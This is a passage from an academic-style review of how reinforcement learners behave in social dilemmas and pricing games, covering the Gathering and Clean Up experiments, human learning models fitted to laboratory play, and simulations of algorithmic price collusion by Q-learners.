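Groups went through three phases. In the first, which the paper calls naïvety and which lasted roughly 900 episodes, agents wandered about and picked what they came across. They found no use for the beam and soon stopped firing it, so peace rose. In the second phase, tragedy, agents had become so good at finding apples that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random. The third phase, maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. When apples were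 scarce, an agent could gain by putting a rival in time-out, and agents gradually learned to do this when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because agents in time-out don't harvest, which gave the apples time to regrow.

The group's total reward was about the same at the end as at the beginning, but the agents had gone from peace to widespread conflict, a change visible only in the peace metric. Individual reward is just as misleading, because the agents' rewards collapsed while they were getting better at harvesting.

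Perolat and his co-authors also ran the game without the beam, and the agents ended up with much less sustainable policies. This is good evidence that the conflict caused the recovery, not more practice alone. Removing agents at random, equally often, would have shown whether it mattered who was removed and where. It may well have mattered, because when only one agent out of twelve had a beam, that agent kept the others out of a small territory, maintained a healthy stock there and collected more than they did. The others depleted most of the rest of the map.

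The researchers studied the incentives with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoff of each of two choices against the number of players who make one of them. After 3,000 episodes, firing the beam gave a higher average payoff than not firing it, however many others fired, so in equilibrium everyone fires. According to the paper, the group would have done best with seven agents who never fired and five who did.

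### The same kinds of game in SocialJax

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt nine social dilemmas for graphics processors, where they run at least 50 times faster than an earlier suite. Three are versions of the harvesting game. In another, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. The learners mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The table compares agents that learned from their own rewards with agents that all received the group's reward.

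| Game | Return, own reward | Return, common reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 |
| Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 |
| Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |

In all three harvesting games, the selfish learners left fewer than two apples on the map. They stayed in the tragedy phase even though they had a beam, as the 2017 agents did. This comparison cannot show why they didn't recover like the 2017 agents, because the learning rule was not the only difference. The maps were also different, there were seven agents, and apples grew back two to ten times more slowly.

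Guo and his co-authors added a metric to each game because returns do not fully capture behaviour. In the harvesting game, they counted the apples left on the map. This count works for selfish agents but fails for very unselfish ones. On the open map, agents designed to value only the rewards of others left 38 apples, while agents with a common reward left 24. But the first group's return was 255, compared with 420 for the second, because its agents left apples for each other that nobody picked.

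In their Schelling diagrams, Guo and his co-authors count an agent as a defector if it learned from its own reward, which in practice means it overharvests, whereas Perolat and his co-authors compare agents that shoot with agents that don't. On the open map, one overharvester severely harms the whole group. On the map with one-entrance rooms it takes more than one, because a lone defector that has emptied the first room still has to find its way into the second.

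### Several rules in one environment

To attribute an outcome to a learning rule, a researcher has to change the rule and keep the game the same. Caftory and colleagues did this with the harvesting game while studying a design question, whether agents can learn from rewards based on the four metrics. Their deep Q-learners went through the tragedy of the commons and recovered, as in the 2017 study, but their PPO learners never recovered under any settings or training length the researchers tried.

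This comparison suggests that selfish trial-and-error learning is not enough to produce the recovery, since PPO also learns that way. Caftory and his co-authors suspect that the difference lies in old data. A deep Q-learner keeps training on stored experience, some of it from before the collapse, while PPO learns only from recent play, which after the collapse consists entirely of greedy behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but they show only a single run of the deep Q-learners, and the two algorithms also explore in different ways. Varying only how much experience the deep Q-learners store would test the explanation more directly.

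### Settings as treatments

Designers tune a system by trying many learning rates, exploration rates and network sizes and reporting the best combination. In a descriptive study, this hides how much the outcome depends on the settings, and a researcher who tunes until the agents cooperate has chosen the conclusion in advance. The researcher can instead vary a setting deliberately and report every result, as Leibo and colleagues did with network size.

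An experiment can also vary the environment. Perolat and his co-authors built three maps with identical apples but different walls. On one map each region had a single entrance, on another each had several, and the third had no walls. Rewards were more unequal on the single-entrance map, because the first agent to learn how to guard a region could keep most of the apples there for itself. The researchers then tracked this early leader over time, which avoids the problem of rotating winners. Its advantage eventually faded, except on a fourth map where one region was richer than the rest.

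Testing only two values of a learning rule's parameter is often not enough to show how it affects the outcome. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied how long Q-learners take to reach the equilibrium of a pricing game. When the agents valued the future highly, raising the learning rate first shortened this time, then lengthened it, then shortened it again. A study with two learning rates could have reported either effect. Guo and his co-authors tested five evenly spaced levels of concern for others, from no concern to concern only for others. Returns on the open harvesting map were 80, 69, 68, 238 and 255, so the first two increases in concern did not raise returns.

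### Repeated runs and their spread

Two runs with the same rule and settings can end differently, because the random seed determines the initial networks and every exploratory move. The outcome of a single run may therefore be due to chance. A reviewer of the harvesting study, which was published at the NIPS conference (2017), asked how many runs its learning curves were based on. The problem persists in the settings that Guo and his co-authors list for Clean Up, which specify one seed, although another of their tables reports a spread.

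An average over many runs can also hide differences between them. Suppose agents end up cooperating 90% of the time in half of all runs and 10% in the other half. With 100 runs, the average is about 50% and its 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way, yet no run ends near 50%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a confidence interval measures certainty about the mean, not variation among agents. It recommends plotting individual runs and, for anyone interested in what each agent does, reporting tolerance intervals, which are meant to cover a stated share of the runs.

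A simpler measure is the number of training runs that end in each type of outcome. Wei and colleagues used a version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. They trained a pair of agents in each of ten runs and called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode. With selfish learners, one agent was a cleaner and the other free-rode in all ten runs. With learners averse to unequal rewards, both agents were cleaners in two runs, only one was in seven, and neither was in one.

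Even if all ten runs end in the same outcome, a different outcome could still be fairly common. If it occurred in 26% of runs, there would be a 5% chance of not seeing it in ten. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that trustworthy confidence intervals for a ranking of algorithms could require more than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Ranking algorithms is a different task, so that figure does not apply directly here, but few studies of social dilemmas with deep learners use close to that many seeds.

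### The path and the stopping point

The harvesting experiment would have led to different conclusions if it had been stopped at different times. After 500 episodes, the agents were at peace and the stock was plentiful. After 1,400, they had depleted the stock, and after 4,000, they were in a conflict that preserved it. Showing the whole path helps readers avoid mistaking a phase for the outcome, but it can't reveal a change that comes after the simulation ends. Goll and colleagues' Q-learners, for instance, cooperated for two million rounds before they stopped cooperating.

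Xu and Zhao show how serious this can get. Their Q-learners cannot respond to past moves, and they play a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and simple price competition. Simulations of such learners often end in cooperation, or in high prices. Xu and Zhao prove that if exploration continues but is extremely rare, only the equilibrium (mutual defection, or the lowest price) survives in the long run. (Wunder and colleagues' endless cycles are no counterexample, since they assumed frequent exploration and very small learning steps.)

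Learners can take a very long time to reach the equilibrium. Exploration sometimes moves them towards it and sometimes away from it, by raising their estimates for actions that give low rewards. Xu and Zhao approximate this as a random walk. If the equilibrium is 20 steps away, and each exploratory move leads a step forward with probability 0.3 and a step back with probability 0.2, their formula gives an average of 180 moves to reach it. With the two probabilities swapped, the average is about 99,500. At a distance of 40 steps, the figures are 380 and about 330 million. When both agents explored at random, the walk mostly drifted backwards, and a higher discount factor made the walk longer and the drift worse.

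So the simulations and the proof are both right, but they apply to different time horizons. Which one is relevant depends on how many rounds the real agents will play before something else changes.

### Mixed populations

Self-play is still the most common arrangement, according to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), but it confounds the effect of a rule with the effect of everyone using it. In the extreme case, all agents share one network, as in the main SocialJax experiments. Guo and his co-authors found nearly identical learning curves with separate networks, which suggests that sharing has little effect on returns. The curves are weaker evidence about inequality, because agents that share a network cannot differ in who learns first to guard an entrance.

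*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning (2024)* mixed ordinary gradient learners with learners that anticipate how their own play will change what an opponent learns. In Stag Hunt, populations made up only of ordinary learners did not all come to hunt stag, but enough anticipating learners could pull the ordinary ones towards it. In Hawk-Dove, also called Chicken, self-play had suggested that anticipating learners would lean towards the aggressive strategy, but in mixed populations half of each kind played aggressively and half played peacefully. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* found that a difference in learning rates alone can also change the outcome.

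### When an implementation detail is the finding

A sceptic could reply that such results are about software, because the social outcome changes when someone changes a default setting that no economist or biologist would think worth mentioning.

In most simulations of competing Q-learners, both firms change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied this timing by changing the probability that one firm updates when the other does. Learners that could not see each other's prices kept prices high when they always updated together, but hardly did so when they updated independently.

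With only a high and a low price, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and learners give up the low price for the same reason that Wunder and colleagues' learners stopped defecting: their estimates of its value fall. If both switch together, they earn more and keep charging the high price. If only one can switch, its rival still charges the low price, so it earns little and switches back. To test this, Conjeaud and his co-authors let two learners update together for 100,000 rounds, then made them update at different times. The learners soon failed to return to the high price and ended up charging the low one most of the time.

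Another default is that Q-learners correct only the estimate for the action they took. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion (2022)* shows that if they also correct the other estimates, using what those actions would have earned, competition becomes the only resting point. (Confusingly, this literature uses "asynchronous" both for correcting one estimate at a time and for firms that update at different times.)

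Such a detail is a flaw when the conclusion is broader than the detail allows. For example, "Q-learners learn to keep prices high" is too broad if it holds only for learners that update at the same time. It is also a flaw if readers cannot find out what the detail was. The harvesting paper gives the length of an episode as 1,000 steps in one place and 1,100 in another, and two of its three reviewers asked for the code.

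A detail of the simulation becomes a finding when researchers vary it on purpose, explain how it works, and can say what it corresponds to outside the simulation. Timing meets all three conditions. Bidders in a repeated auction act at the same moment, while shops usually change prices in response to their stock or customers, so the result indicates where to expect this kind of high price.

By the same standard, the beam is part of Perolat and colleagues' finding because they ran the game with and without it, but they used deep Q-learning by default. They concluded that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons. However, the PPO results of Caftory and colleagues support only the narrower claim that some trial-and-error learners restore the commons if they can also drive each other off it.

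## Evidence from people on which learning rules match human play

If one learning rule restores a commons and another ruins it, applying either result to a fishing village requires knowing which rule is closer to how fishers learn. This is the descriptive question in its 2007 sense. Most data on people comes from laboratory games much smaller than Gathering, and most rules researchers have fitted to that data are much simpler than deep Q-learning.

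### A rule with two parameters

The approach goes back to Roth and Erev (1995), who asked in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* how much of people's behaviour a very simple rule could reproduce. They wanted the rule to fit two robust findings from psychology: people tend to repeat choices that have turned out well, and they learn quickly at first and more slowly later. The rule could use only information the players had, and it could not rely on beliefs that an experimenter couldn't observe.

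In their basic model, each action has a propensity, which grows by whatever payoff the action earns. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its propensity. If two actions both start at 10 and one earns 5, the probability of choosing that action rises from 50% to 60%. Once both propensities have grown to 100, a payoff of 5 raises the probability only from 50% to about 51%.

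Roth and Erev applied this rule to games in which equilibrium theory predicts that one player gets nearly everything. When nine buyers bid for one object, people reached that outcome within ten rounds. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. People stayed far from the equilibrium in this game, and so did the simulated learners. A responder gives up little by rejecting a low offer, and so learns only slowly to accept one. The proposer loses a lot when such an offer is rejected, and soon learns to offer more.

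The later model that Erev and Roth report is a stochastic version of fictitious play for games with two actions. In round t, the player chooses action k with probability

P_k(t) = e^(λ q_k(t)/S(t)) / Σⱼ e^(λ q_j(t)/S(t))

and then updates two kinds of running average:

q_j(t + 1) = (1 − w) q_j(t) + w x_j(t)

S(t + 1) = (1 − w) S(t) + w |max(t) − x(t)|

- q_j is the propensity to choose action j, which starts at 0.
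- x_j(t) is the payoff that action j earned in round t, or would have earned.
- S is the player's average regret, meaning the gap between the best payoff available in a round, max(t), and the payoff x(t) that the player got. It starts at λ.
- w is the weight of the latest round, and λ sets how strongly payoffs affect choices.

This is Boltzmann exploration with a temperature of S/λ, so players choose more randomly when their recent regret is higher. Suppose λ is 2.7 and the two propensities are 60 and 50. The player chooses the action with the higher propensity 79% of the time when average regret is 20, and 66% of the time when it is 40.

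Erev and Roth took w = 0.45 and λ = 2.7 from a study of people making decisions alone. With w that high, the last five rounds make up 95% of a propensity. An outcome that occurs once in 50 rounds is missing from the last five about 90% of the time, which fits the finding that people who learn from experience pay too little attention to rare events. The model does not represent how a player's choice affects what the opponent will do later.

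### How many pairs of people a prediction is worth

With enough data, a statistical test will reject any model this simple. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, therefore asked how useful each model is. They drew payoffs at random for 40 constant-sum games, in which the two players' expected payoffs always add up to the same amount. They kept only games with a single equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each pair of people played one game for 500 rounds, and players earned 4 cents for each win. They fitted the models' parameters to 30 of the games and tested the predictions on the other ten, each played by nine pairs.

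They measured a model's usefulness by its equivalent number of observations (ENO). Suppose someone wants to predict how often a new player will choose an action, either by using the model or by watching m other people play the same game and averaging how often they choose it. The ENO is the m at which the two methods are equally accurate.

Let V be the variance among people who play the same game in the same role. The average of m people predicts a new person with a mean squared error of V + V/m, where V comes from the new person's own peculiarities and V/m from the luck of the sample. If the model's mean squared error is M, the two are equal when

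m = V / (M − V)

In their 2007 note, Erev and Roth reported an ENO of 16.7 for the learning model and 1.17 for equilibrium. The model predicted play in a new game better than watching 16 other pairs would have, while equilibrium did slightly better than watching one pair. The full study, published the same year, has somewhat different figures, possibly because the note used an earlier analysis. The table shows selected figures from the full study, where "normalised fictitious play" is the learning model described above.

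| Model | Mean squared error, all 500 rounds | ENO, all 500 rounds | ENO, first 100 | ENO, last 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0274 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 12.7 |
| Normalised fictitious play | 0.0274 | 13.6 | 7.1 | 107.1 |
| The same, with parameters from individual decisions | 0.0281 | 9.9 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Hybrid of both kinds, with five parameters | 0.0284 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
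| Equilibrium | 0.0572 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.36 |

The learning models have a large advantage over equilibrium in every version. Differences among the learning models are much less reliable, because the ENO rises steeply as M approaches V. For the last 100 rounds, normalised fictitious play has an ENO of 107.1 with one set of parameters and 12.5 with another, although the second set's mean squared error is only 7% higher.

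Even a large ENO in these games is weak evidence that a model would predict play in social dilemmas. One player's gain was always the other's loss, so two people had nothing to gain by cooperating, even when they played each other for 500 rounds.

### When the same two people keep meeting

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma 300 times against the same opponent. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and −1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got −10. Defecting therefore earned a player 9 more points whatever the other player did. People cooperated in about 30% of the second 50 rounds, but in more than half of the last 50.

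Erev and Roth describe a computerised repetition by Danieli in 2000 that also varied how participants were paired. Participants came in groups of four. In one condition, each group split into two fixed pairs, and cooperation reached 65% in the last block. In the other, which was otherwise identical, the experimenter randomly re-matched the four after every round, and cooperation in the last block was 15%. Players did not sustain cooperation in this condition even though they had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same person again in the next round.

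Simple models without foresight predict that cooperation will decline, which is roughly what happened in the re-matched groups but not in the fixed pairs. More recent data on changing partners are consistent with this. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a human experiment in which people with shuffled partners cooperated 28.5% of the time on average.

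But the number of people is not all that matters. Erev and Roth also cite experiments in which people played a series of ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games, each with a different partner. With experience, they learned to cooperate in the early rounds of each game and defect near the end.

These results suggest that two-player simulations with independent learners, such as Gathering, may model strangers in a crowd better than two neighbours, because the simulated learners cannot reciprocate.

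How well simple models describe people also depends on what people can observe. Erev and Roth report that the models work well when people also see what the other action would have earned, but tend to fail when people see only their own payoff. The models then predict a strong "hot stove" effect, in which a learner that has had bad luck with a risky action avoids it and so never learns that it was worth taking. People show a much weaker effect, apparently because they explore more when exploring is likely to benefit them later. Independent Q-learners see only their own payoffs, so two-player simulations with them combine the two conditions under which rules without foresight have described people worst. Simulations with such rules are more credible for settings like traffic, where each driver has little influence on the others and can see how other routes are doing.

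The gradient learners in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* could do better in brief encounters than in fixed pairs, whereas Danieli's participants showed the opposite pattern. The comparison is loose because each encounter between the gradient learners was itself a repeated game.

### Learning which strategy to use

One remedy is to let reinforcement learning act on whole strategies for the repeated game, such as Tit-for-Tat, as well as on single moves. Erev and Roth simulated players who learned this way in 2001. A player who tries Tit-for-Tat against a willing partner earns more than one who tries defection, so ordinary reinforcement can lead to cooperation. The model then agreed with the finding that many people learn to cooperate. In the mathematical results on selfish learners, cooperation also depended on whether the available policies could respond to the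 partner's last move.

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) used a simple learning model for experiments in which people play many repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas one after another. People in the model learn only whether to cooperate in the first round of each game. In later rounds, they respond to the outcome of the previous round in a way that doesn't change with experience. The model predicted cooperation in held-out data at least as well as machine learning algorithms and models with more parameters. They also used it to predict how cooperation depends on the length of a session.

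If this is right, people have much of their tendency to reciprocate before they start playing, and mainly learn whether to trust their current partners. An agent that starts from random behaviour has to learn both to reciprocate and whether to trust, but simulating it may still help show which conditions favour cooperation. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learners that choose their moves based on the state of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that patterns in the simulations helped predict when people cooperate.

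### Aspirations and lucky runs

Learners can also come to cooperate without foresight or strategies that respond to the partner. In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a model in which this happens by chance. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) replicated the model and analysed its behaviour in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*.

Each player has a probability p of cooperating and a fixed aspiration level A, the payoff above which it is satisfied. After each round, the player computes a stimulus

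s = (payoff − A) / D

where D is the largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs, so that s lies between −1 and 1. If s is positive, the probability of the action just taken moves towards 1 by a share l·s of the remaining distance. If s is negative, that probability falls by a share l·|s|. The learning rate l lies between 0 and 1. (Cross learning is the special case in which every payoff is satisfying.)

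Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 and an aspiration level of 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player a stimulus of 0.5 and mutual defection −0.5. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator −1. Mutual defection thus makes both players more inclined to cooperate, and one-sided defection makes both less inclined. If both cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p per round is

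(l/2) (1 − p) [ (1 − p)² − 3p² ]

This is zero at p = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. The players are drawn to this level and hover around it.

They can leave it through a lucky run of mutual cooperation. Each such round raises both players' probabilities of cooperating, which makes another more likely. If the run lasts long enough, both become practically certain to cooperate, and neither has any reason to change because the payoff of 3 is above the aspiration level. Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion" and describe it as a random walk into a self-reinforcing cooperative equilibrium.

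The time a pair takes to lock into cooperation depends heavily on the learning rate, l. Izquierdo and his co-authors found that with l at 0.5, nearly all pairs had locked in after 512 rounds. With l at 1/16, players' probability of cooperating was still around 0.37 after two million rounds. Slower learners need a much longer chance run of mutual cooperation to lock in. For two players who each cooperate with probability 0.37, the chance of never defecting again is about 1 in 700 at the faster rate and less than 1 in 10²¹ at the slower one.

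Even if players choose the wrong action only once in a thousand rounds, mutual cooperation breaks down from time to time. Fast learners soon return to it, but slower ones may take a long time. With an aspiration level of 0.5, players also find mutual defection satisfying, so they can lock into either outcome. Izquierdo and his co-authors found that players who started at p = 0.9 with this aspiration level reached cooperation about 70% of the time if they made no mistakes. When players made occasional mistakes, the simulations suggested that only mutual defection lasts. A single wrong move is enough to upset mutual cooperation, but players escape mutual defection only if both cooperate in the same round.

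The model can produce the pattern that Rapoport and Chammah saw, with low cooperation at first and more later. It can also explain, in principle, why changing partners reduces cooperation. When four players change partners, all four have to avoid defecting. With the faster learning rate, the chance of this is about 1 in 450,000, compared with 1 in 700 for two players who stay together.

The numbers fit less well for the game that people actually played. With its payoffs and an aspiration level of 0, halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the simulated players hover at about 19% cooperation, close to the 15% among re-matched participants. But mutual cooperation now gives a stimulus of only 0.1, against −1 for being exploited, so hardly any pair would lock into cooperation within 300 rounds at any learning rate, whereas Danieli's fixed pairs reached 65% cooperation.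 Lucky runs are therefore unlikely to explain that experiment unless aspirations work differently than assumed here.

In many experiments with larger groups, people cooperate more when more of their neighbours cooperated in the previous round, which is known as conditional cooperation. In some, this holds only for people who themselves cooperated in the previous round, a variant called "moody" conditional cooperation. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated 100 aspiration learners on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours for 25 rounds, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Both patterns appeared even though the learners could not see what their neighbours did.

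This happens because a player's payoff reflects how many neighbours cooperated. With an aspiration level of 0.5, a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours gets 0 and is dissatisfied, while one with four gets 3 and is keen to continue cooperating. A defector gets at least 1, so it is always satisfied and keeps defecting whatever its neighbours do.

This supports aspiration learning, but not the idea that people overcome dilemmas through lucky runs of cooperation. The patterns appeared when the aspiration level was between 0 and 1, where mutual defection is satisfying. They disappeared at 2, where mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players. Ezaki and colleagues also compared their simulations with the general shape of the experimental results rather than fitting them to individual people's choices.

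### People and deep reinforcement learners in the same dilemma

Until recently, nobody had checked whether people behave like deep reinforcement learners in a game designed for such learners. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They had 120 people play in groups of five, and trained 120 artificial agents for each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had their own colour, and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and nobody could see how much each had cleaned.

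The agents were independent learners with separate networks and, unlike the 2017 agents in Gathering, a memory. They used an actor-critic method. Selfish agents generally fail in Clean Up, so the researchers added an internal reward for reputation to the reward for apples:

rᵢ = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the amount the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers drew α from the range 2.4 to 3.0 and β from the range 0.16 to 0.20. At the middle of these ranges, an agent 2 units below the average loses 5.4 points, while an agent 2 units above it loses only 0.36. An agent is thus penalized much more for doing less than its share than for being taken advantage of.

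When they became identifiable, both people and agents cleaned more, collected more apples, and took turns at the river more often. Both were also less inclined to divide the river into territories, although this would have been another way to share the work.

The effects of identifiability on people and agents were more alike in direction than in size. The paper's F statistics imply that, leaving aside stable differences between groups, identifiability accounts for about 39% of the variation in how much people cleaned and 78% of the variation in how much agents cleaned. For turn-taking, the figures are about 9% for people and 71% for agents.

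The effect of anonymity on the agents is also not very surprising, because their internal reward depends on comparing contributions, and the researchers corrupted that information in the anonymous condition. Turn-taking is better evidence because nobody built it in. Hughes and his co-authors suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than separate territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the apples soon become scarcer, and a player can learn from this when to go to the river. Agents that move at random hardly ever stay within small separate territories long enough to learn that territories work.

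The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about which learning rule people use. The researchers compared people with agents that had finished training, so they tested the agents' final policies and not how the agents learned them. They also used only one learning algorithm. A different one with the same reputation reward might have fitted just as well, and the researchers say that other models may explain their findings.

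### Why several rules fit the same data

It is hard to tell which learning rule people use, partly because a different rule and a different reward can explain the same behavior. A person who cooperates more than a simple learner would may learn in a more sophisticated way, or may value cooperation itself. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) applied a simple learning rule to people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against zero-determinant strategies, which are fixed strategies that force a set relationship between the two players' scores. A fixed opponent helps because only the person is learning. The predictions improved when mutual cooperation counted for more than the points it earned. But the main results also held for many variants of the learning rule, so these data provide little evidence about which variant people follow.

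More flexible learning models don't necessarily predict play better. The five-parameter hybrid had the lowest error of any learning model on the 30 games that Erev and colleagues used for fitting, but it predicted the ten new games slightly worse than simpler models did. Accurate predictions may also reveal little about learning. In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) built a statistical model that, from information about the structure of the game, predicted cooperation in experiments with designs they had not used for calibration.

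A more promising approach is to choose conditions in which the rules predict different behavior. Erev and colleagues remark that differences among learning models become much clearer when people get limited feedback and when some important outcomes are rare. Hughes and his co-authors use anonymity in a similar way. In several earlier models, agents cooperate in Clean Up because they care about how evenly rewards are distributed. Hiding players' identities should not affect such agents, but it did affect people.

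A learning rule can closely match how people play throughout an experiment and still be wrong about where their play would eventually end up. Roth and Erev found that rules with quite different long-run outcomes made similar predictions over the number of rounds that people had played. Most experiments with people last between ten and a few hundred rounds, while Leibo and colleagues trained their agents in Gathering for 40 million steps.

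## Evidence from pricing algorithms in simulations and markets

Firms may use a learning rule that no person follows. In that case, the descriptive question is whether pricing algorithms that learn independently end up charging more than competitive prices.

Many sellers automate their prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had done so by 2015. It is less clear that their programs learn like those in simulations, because firms seldom disclose how their software works. Most simulations use Q-learning, but according to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing.

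### Two Q-learners in a simulated market

Calvano and his co-authors put two Q-learners in charge of two competing firms. In each period, both firms set a price at the same moment, and customers buy from firm 1, from firm 2 or not at all. With prices p₁ and p₂, firm i sells

qᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 )

Each unit costs 1 to produce, so firm i's profit is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge about 1.473, which serves as the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.925.

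Each learner chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so it can respond to its rival's last move. With 225 possible pairs, its Q-table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The learners choose at random at first, and exploration then fades towards zero. In the version the paper examines most closely, the learning rate is 0.15, and each entry gets about 20 updates from random exploration alone. A session ends when neither learner's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods.

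To measure the outcome, the researchers use the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a firm's average profit after learning, π_N its profit at the competitive price and π_M its profit at the monopoly price. By the demand formula, π_N is about 0.223 and π_M about 0.337. Over 1,000 sessions, the profit gain averaged 85%. Each firm thus earned about 0.320 per period, or 44% more than under competition. When the researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average stayed between 70% and 90%.

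High prices also survived several changes to the market.

| Market | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two firms, large random swings in demand | 70% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

### Punishing a price cut, or never learning to make one

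Suppose both firms charge 1.78. If one cut its price to 1.58, its profit in that period would rise from 0.322 to 0.353. The firm may hold its price because its rival would respond with a cut, and the firm would then lose more than it had gained. It may also hold its price because it has never learned that the cut would raise its profit. The memoryless learners in earlier sections kept prices high for the second reason. Their estimates of what a low price would earn were wrong.

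A firm whose program merely fails to compete is losing money and has reason to replace it, but if the rival would retaliate against a price cut, even a perfect program would keep the price high. Many economists therefore reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. Others use "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

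Calvano and colleagues first weakened the threat of punishment by lowering γ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted. The profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that 16% could come from rounding, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 available prices. Learners without memory, which cannot punish, also priced almost competitively.

The researchers then froze the trained strategies and forced one learner to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then gradually returned to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods.

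The demand formula shows why the forced cut is unprofitable. After cutting to 1.58, the firm on average charges about 1.55 in the next period, against the rival's 1.54, and earns about 0.25. That is 0.07 less than it would have earned at the old prices, a loss more than twice the 0.03 it gained from the cut. Forced cuts reduced discounted profits by 3–4% on average and were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

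### A price rise gets the same response

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market for two million periods each. On average, prices ended 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This agrees well with the original result, because the profit gain is about 87% when both firms charge a price at that level.

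The response to a forced cut was also the same as before. But when the researchers forced one learner to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival again lowered its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. The average fall was from 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to price rises. A strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price can be part of an equilibrium, but a firm defending a high price has no obvious reason to start a price war when its rival charges more.

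The return to high prices is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the strategies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of learners, all 225 possible starting price pairs eventually led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices in those cases would recover after any disturbance. Even Q-tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained pairs.

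A lookup table can map any pair of prices to any other, so a mechanical return can easily take prices further from their original level before bringing them back. Calvano and colleagues had argued that such a return could hardly explain why, after a small cut, both firms cut their prices further before recovering. This would be a good argument if a mechanical return always moved prices closer to their original level.

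Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each learner with a scripted rival that charges a high price until the learner undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 learners, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and so lost the high price for good.

The two studies disagree most about whether the learners could have earned more. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each learner's strategy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they reached, and that learners lost only 0.2% of their profits on average by not playing a best reply. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible plan against a rival whose strategy was held fixed, which could involve many price changes, earned 17.5% more on average than the learned strategy. Both learners were already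 playing a best reply in only one pair.

They suggest that the 2020 figure counts only the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe that figure as a comparison with the best reply, so the results are hard to reconcile unless this suggestion is right. Differences in training explain at most part of the gap, because five pairs trained with the original stopping rule could still have gained 10.4%.

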